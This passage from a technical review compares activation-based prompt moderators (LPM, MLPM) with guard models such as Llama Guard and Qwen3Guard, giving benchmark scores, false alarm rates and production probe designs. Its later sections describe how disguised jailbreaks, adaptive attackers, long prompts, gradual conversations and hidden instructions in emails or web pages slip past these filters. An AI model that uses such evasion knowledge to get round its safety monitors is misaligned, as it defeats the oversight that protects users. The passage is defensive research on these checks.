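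The appendix scores are identical to the paper's own results for logistic regression and XGBoost, which suggests that they come from the same runs. If the appendix scores are correct, LPM is nearly level with the better competing method on OLMo2, at 89.44. That would weaken the claim that prototypes clearly beat other ways of reading activations, but not the claim that they beat guard models such as Llama Guard 3.

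### False alarms on harmless prompts

The seven harmless datasets contain 6,982 prompts, including school maths problems, coding tasks, exam questions and everyday instructions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give true negative rates for MLPM but not for LPM. MLPM on Llama3-8B left an average of 99.20% of prompts per dataset unflagged, compared with 99.57% for Llama Guard 3 and 98.67% for WildGuard.

MLPM raised 45 false alarms, Llama Guard 3 raised 17, and WildGuard raised 62. Most of MLPM's false alarms came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, where it flagged 31 of 805 prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 11. All three false alarm rates are low, but MLPM would interrupt more than twice as many legitimate users as Llama Guard 3.

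Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, but they missed many more unsafe prompts. Granite Guardian failed to flag a third of the HarmBench prompts, and ShieldGemma nearly half.

Maths problems rarely look dangerous, so these datasets are an easy test. The harmless prompts in WildGuardMix are harder because many are designed to resemble harmful requests.

### Refusing the prompts that MLPM flags

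Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM as a working filter on WildGuardMix. The system gave a simple refusal to every prompt that MLPM flagged and let the language model answer the rest. WildGuard again judged the replies.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully: without filter | With filter | Harmless prompts refused: without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.25% | 15.92% | 1.90% | 6.24% |
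| Qwen3-8B | 50.53% | 18.30% | 2.22% | 6.24% |
| Llama3-8B | 36.21% | 15.52% | 2.54% | 5.93% |
| OLMo2-7B | 20.82% | 14.59% | 5.93% | 6.03% |

With Mistral, the filter cut the number of harmful answers from 590 to 120 and raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 18 to 59. The four models differed widely in how often they gave harmful answers without the filter, but only slightly with it, because most of the remaining harmful answers depend on which prompts the filter misses. Models that already refuse well gain less from the filter. OLMo2's rate of harmful answers fell by only six percentage points, but it refused just one more harmless prompt.

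Gentler interventions were less effective. With a safety instruction added to its prompt, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 54% of harmful prompts and refused 3.5% of harmless ones. Steering Llama3-8B's activations on every prompt made the model refuse 54% of harmless prompts. Steering only on prompts that MLPM flagged reduced this to 5%, but the model then gave harmful answers to 45% of harmful prompts, more than the 36% it gave with no intervention.

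Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on the chat model Tulu-2 with the WildJailbreak prompts. With WildGuard as the filter, the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the system refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of the harmful prompts still got harmful answers. The 2.4% isn't directly comparable with MLPM's 15.92%, because the test prompts were different and WildGuard checked the replies as well as the prompts.

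### What guard models offer besides accuracy

Checking replies is probably the most useful thing a guard model can do that LPM can't. A harmful request that gets past the input check may still produce an obviously harmful answer, which a guard model could then catch.

This is a limit of LPM's design rather than of activation-based moderation in general. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier on a chat model's last-layer hidden states to score each token as the model writes. With Gemma2-9B, the classifier averaged an F1 of 84.3 on two datasets of replies, compared with 81.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 84.1 for WildGuard. With Llama3.1-8B, however, its average was 79.7, below Llama Guard 3. The classifier took 0.4 milliseconds per token with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which needs 48 milliseconds to generate each token.

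Llama Guard and the 15-class version of MLPM also output a hazard category, but MLPM's is often wrong. Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's category performance differently, so the two can't be ranked on it.

An operator can add a rule to Llama Guard by writing a sentence in its hazard list, whereas LPM needs labelled examples of what the rule forbids. Writing a sentence is quicker, but examples may work better when the rule's boundary is hard to put into words. Guard models also work with closed models, since they need only the text of a conversation.

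### Guard models released since 2025

Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores for Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard on six of LPM's eight datasets, which allows an indirect comparison.

On each of these datasets, the two papers' scores differ by at most 0.4 points for Llama Guard 3 and 0.9 points for WildGuard, so the comparison is reasonable. It isn't exact, because their scores for ShieldGemma differ by as much as eight points. The averages below also include HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests.

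| Moderator | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis | WildGuardMix | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM on OLMo2-7B | 73.7 | 74.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| LPM on Llama3-8B | 73.0 | 64.8 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LPM on Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 67.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5 | 53.8 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
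| Llama Guard 4 | 73.5 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 76.8 |

Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on all six datasets. *RealGuard* (2026) also reports a lower F1 score for Llama Guard 4 on harmful requests, 65.5 compared with 68.8 for Llama Guard 3. Since LPM outperforms Llama Guard 3, it would probably outperform Llama Guard 4 too.

Qwen3Guard is a stronger competitor. Its 8-billion-parameter version, trained on more than 1.19 million examples, beats LPM on the similar Qwen3-8B by two to three points in either mode. LPM on OLMo2 matches that version of Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 over seven datasets takes the better mode's score on each dataset, so it is too high for a direct comparison.

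Newer guards score even higher. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average prompt F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for the 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of its companion model, HaloGuard 1.0, on the six datasets above plus Aegis 2.0. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test LPM or MLPM on Aegis 2.0, but even with OLMo2, its best model, LPM would need an impossible score of more than 100 there to average 92.1 across all seven. The smaller HaloGuard also weakens the objection that guard models add a lot of computation, though it still has to process every prompt separately.

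The available scores for gpt-oss-safeguard are for checking replies, which LPM doesn't do. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, the 20-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 80.9 over six datasets, compared with 83.6 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured the share of harmful replies each guard caught in 11 categories of harm. Depending on the category, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 71% to 99%, the strict 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 85% to 100%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 42% to 87%.

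## Tests on unfamiliar data, other models and attackers

The scores for LPM and MLPM so far come from prototypes computed on WildGuardMix. To see how much depends on that choice, Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained MLPM on two other datasets, Aegis and ToxicChat, and on all three together. These are average F1 scores over the same eight datasets of harmful prompts as before:

| Training data | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
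|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |
| Aegis | 82.00 | 80.47 | 82.46 | 79.94 |
| ToxicChat | 82.40 | 75.93 | 84.33 | 76.85 |
| All three | 88.56 | 88.02 | 89.39 | 86.07 |

Mistral loses 7 points with Aegis as the training data and almost 12 with ToxicChat. Judging by its HarmBench scores, it caught 235 of the 239 harmful prompts after training on WildGuardMix, 147 after Aegis and 124 after ToxicChat. OLMo2 loses less than 6 points with ToxicChat.

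Some of this loss comes from specialisation. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot, and training on it raised Mistral's score on ToxicChat's test prompts from 66.3 to 80.2. When all three datasets were used for training, Mistral scored 76.8 on ToxicChat and its WildGuardMix score did not fall. An operator with labelled examples of real traffic should therefore add them to WildGuardMix rather than use them alone.

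LPM's scores would probably drop more than MLPM's if the training data changed. The same tests included a single-layer method whose scores match those of logistic regression on the last layer. On Mistral, this method lost 11.7 points with Aegis and 14.2 with ToxicChat, compared with 7.1 and 11.6 for MLPM. LPM may lose a similar amount because it is also a linear rule on the last layer.

### Small training sets

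An operator who wants to cover a new kind of harm may have only a few examples of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on random samples of WildGuardMix and measured F1:

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 82.68 | 86.18 | 87.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.57 | 85.05 | 87.01 |
| OLMo2-7B | 85.65 | 87.07 | 87.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.24 | 83.96 | 86.12 |

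The paper's caption calls these figures averages over all the harmful datasets, but its main text says they are for WildGuardMix alone. The text is probably right, because the full-data scores listed beside them for competing methods are the same as those methods' WildGuardMix scores. If so, the experiment tests small samples only on familiar kinds of prompts.

Even so, a small sample from the same dataset as the test prompts can work better than a full training set from another dataset. On WildGuardMix's test prompts, Mistral scored 85.1 with 1,000 WildGuardMix examples, 77.1 with the full Aegis training set and 66.7 with the full ToxicChat training set.

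LPM should also work with small samples, since it uses the same estimate of the inverse covariance matrix and has no layer weights to learn. With only 100 examples, the ridge term dominates that estimate, which makes the distance closer to Euclidean but keeps it stable.

### Dependence on the underlying model

An activation-based detector works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, a limitation that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) also notes. An operator who switches models has to compute new prototypes, which may work less well than the old ones.

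They are usually much worse for base models, which have had pretraining but no training to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones:

| Model | Average F1, instruction-tuned | Average F1, base | XSTest F1, instruction-tuned | XSTest F1, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 88.30 | 78.34 | 97.44 | 76.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.55 | 77.63 | 96.10 | 71.38 |
| OLMo2-7B | 90.18 | 79.99 | 96.91 | 82.70 |
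| Qwen3-8B | 85.95 | 81.82 | 92.23 | 80.95 |

MLPM did worse with the base version of Llama3-8B than with the instruction-tuned version, and false alarms seem to account for much of the difference. With the base version, it caught 227 of the 239 HarmBench prompts, only 10 fewer than with the instruction-tuned version. But it flagged 14% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, up from 4%, and its score fell by 21 points on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

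On intermediate versions of OLMo2-7B, MLPM averaged 50.1 after a billion tokens of pretraining, 72.1 after 42 billion and 80.0 after about five trillion. For comparison, a moderator that flags every prompt scores 70.8. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, then raised the average to 89.6, and all later training added only 0.6 points. Models also start learning to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, so MLPM may be detecting part of the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the prompt.

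Larger models help somewhat. Llama's average rises from 84.8 with 1 billion parameters to 90.5 with 70 billion, but OLMo2 does no better with 32 billion than with 7 billion.

MLPM can score well on harmful prompts and still raise many false alarms. With a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, it averaged 85.2 on the harmful datasets but flagged 51% of 2,744 ordinary exam questions from MMLU. With the standard instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, it flagged none of them. An operator would need to test each new model on harmless prompts before relying on its prototypes.

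Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a moderator can use the hidden state at the end of that chain. For Qwen3 models with more than 1.7 billion parameters, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that this raised F1 by at most half a point. That gain hardly justifies generating the whole chain for a prompt that the system may refuse.

MLPM also worked with models that accept images. On HoliSafe, a safety benchmark for such models, it reached an F1 of 92.3 with Gemma3-4B and 95.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best competing activation-based method scored 91.3 and 94.1.

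### Errors by type of harm

MLPM's trouble with stereotypes and sexual content extends to fraud, privacy and copyright. These are the shares of WildGuardMix prompts that it misclassified with all four of the main language models:

| Type of prompt | Misclassified with all four models |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 23.68% |
| Sexual content | 19.15% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 16.67% |
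| Individuals' private information | 14.81% |
| Copyright violations | 12.90% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.39% |
| Hate speech, cyberattacks, violence | 0% |

A prompt counts only if MLPM got it wrong with all four models, so the error rate with any single model is at least this high. The zeros mean that no violent prompt was misclassified with all four models, though MLPM may have missed some with one or two. Errors that recur across models from four developers probably come from the training examples or disputable labels, so changing the language model is unlikely to fix them.

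### Harm or wording

If harmful prompts in the training data are worded differently from harmless ones, a classifier can separate them without detecting harm. *False Sense of Security* argues that this is how classifiers based on hidden states usually succeed. The objection applies to LPM, which is mathematically a linear probe.

The researchers trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, which LPM also uses. Each classifier was trained on one harmless dataset and one malicious one. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B and malicious examples from BeaverTails, the classifier detected 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, another malicious dataset. With malicious examples from ForbiddenQuestions, it detected 7.5% and 15%. On familiar datasets, even a classifier that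 only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate.

GPT-4o then rewrote malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The Llama classifier correctly judged only 21% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts safe. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the classifier judged 98% safe. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which use alarming words innocently, as in killing a Python process.

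LPM, trained on WildGuardMix, does far better. On Llama3-8B, it caught 98% of HarmBench's prompts, and its XSTest score implies 7 false alarms among 249 harmless prompts, or 3%. The most likely explanation is the training data. For its tests on unfamiliar datasets, *False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on at most 500 examples from each training dataset, and the harmless examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions. WildGuardMix has plain and disguised prompts in both classes, so wording predicts the label less well. MLPM's results with other training data support this explanation, as its XSTest score on Llama fell from 97.4 to 79.4 when it was trained on Aegis.

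But WildGuardMix also includes harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, so the low false alarm rate may partly reflect familiarity with such prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test LPM on cleaned versions of harmful prompts, which would have been more informative.

The two studies also differ on instruction tuning. It raised MLPM's average by 4 to 10 points, but in *False Sense of Security* it made little difference, with 47% accuracy on AdvBench for the base Llama and 42% for the tuned one. This would make sense if those classifiers relied mostly on wording, since they would then gain little from a clearer internal signal of harm.

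More varied training data reduces the problem without removing it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and tested linear probes on each dataset after training them on the others. It reported AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. On the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 for new prompts from datasets used in training and 0.912 for datasets left out of training. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset from the hidden state with 89% accuracy, so a probe could learn the quirks of each dataset instead of signs of harm.

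Fomin also found that the best token to read depends on the data. When HarmBench was the unfamiliar dataset, the probe recognised 65% of its prompts from the last token of the whole prompt, where LPM reads, but only 43% from the last token of the user's message. On another dataset, llmail, it recognised 29% from the last token of the whole prompt and 71% from the last token of the user's message.

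Adding an instruction to the prompt can make a probe more reliable on unfamiliar data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify it, and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 3.8 points, and from 81 to 91 on HarmBench. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on trigger words in the instruction. They do not claim that the probe detects harm itself. LPM could use the same technique, which would add about 29 tokens to each prompt.

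Guard models have trouble with unfamiliar prompts too. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts, then disguised each prompt in three ways. Llama Guard caught 72% of the original prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised versions.

Yang and colleagues built a small guard model that marks a prompt as unfamiliar based on its distance from the nearest class average, as Lee and colleagues did with images. The model detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked were unfamiliar, although its training included some jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input. An operator could add the same check to LPM and send the prompts it marks to a second moderator.

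### Activation classifiers in commercial systems

Google and Anthropic have tested activation classifiers on their commercial models under conditions that the LPM and MLPM benchmarks do not cover. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the detectors that Google deployed.

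Long prompts caused the worst failure. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues largely solved this with a probe based on the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, which missed only 3% of the long attacks.

LPM avoids this form of dilution because it doesn't average over tokens. But it relies on the last token's hidden state to reflect harm from anywhere in the prompt, which may be hard when there is one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) also cites a finding by Kale and Vishwanath that hidden-state probes are sensitive to changes in prompt length. Chrabąszcz and colleagues timed MLPM on prompts of up to 1,024 tokens but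 did not measure how its accuracy changes with length.

Conversations that turn harmful gradually were even harder to detect. The improved Gemini probe missed 26% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14%. In a combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. This system had a lower overall error rate than either model alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error estimates are uncertain, though, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

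Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors the whole exchange, including the reply, and sends suspicious cases to a fine-tuned language model. The final score combines the outputs of both. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

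A first-stage moderator can therefore flag prompts much more readily than one that refuses them itself. LPM could use a lower threshold to catch more harmful prompts and let a guard model clear the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone. Their probe worked best using every layer, whereas MLPM worked best with a small selection of layers.

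These systems are evidence that activation classifiers that need little compute can be useful in practice. Their success rates don't apply to LPM, though, because both systems target a single area of harm and use probes trained extensively for it.

### Attackers and untested conditions

WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain many jailbreaks, but they are fixed collections that predate LPM, so LPM's scores on them measure how well it recognises known tactics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test LPM against an attacker who keeps revising a prompt until it gets past LPM. Research has shown that attackers who target activation-based detectors can evade them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

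Cunningham and colleagues did have people try to defeat their system. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, the testers found one serious weakness but no single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. The result applies to the whole system, which includes a second classifier and monitoring of replies. LPM, as an input filter, has neither.

LPM and MLPM also remain untested on multi-turn conversations. One of the harmless datasets, MTBench, contains them, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues used only the first instruction from each. They report no separate results for languages other than English. The multilingual results in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* are encouraging, but prototypes from English prompts may still be poorly positioned for prompts in another language.

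LPM may also miss instructions that a third party hides in web pages, emails or other documents the model reads. Fomin found that linear probes detected such attacks better than Llama Guard at the same false alarm rate. But those probes' training data included other examples of hidden instructions, whereas LPM's unsafe prototype is the average hidden state of harmful requests. An instruction to email someone's search history to a stranger has no obviously harmful topic, so its hidden state may well be closer to the safe average. An operator could add a prototype for hidden instructions, but no published result shows how well that would work.
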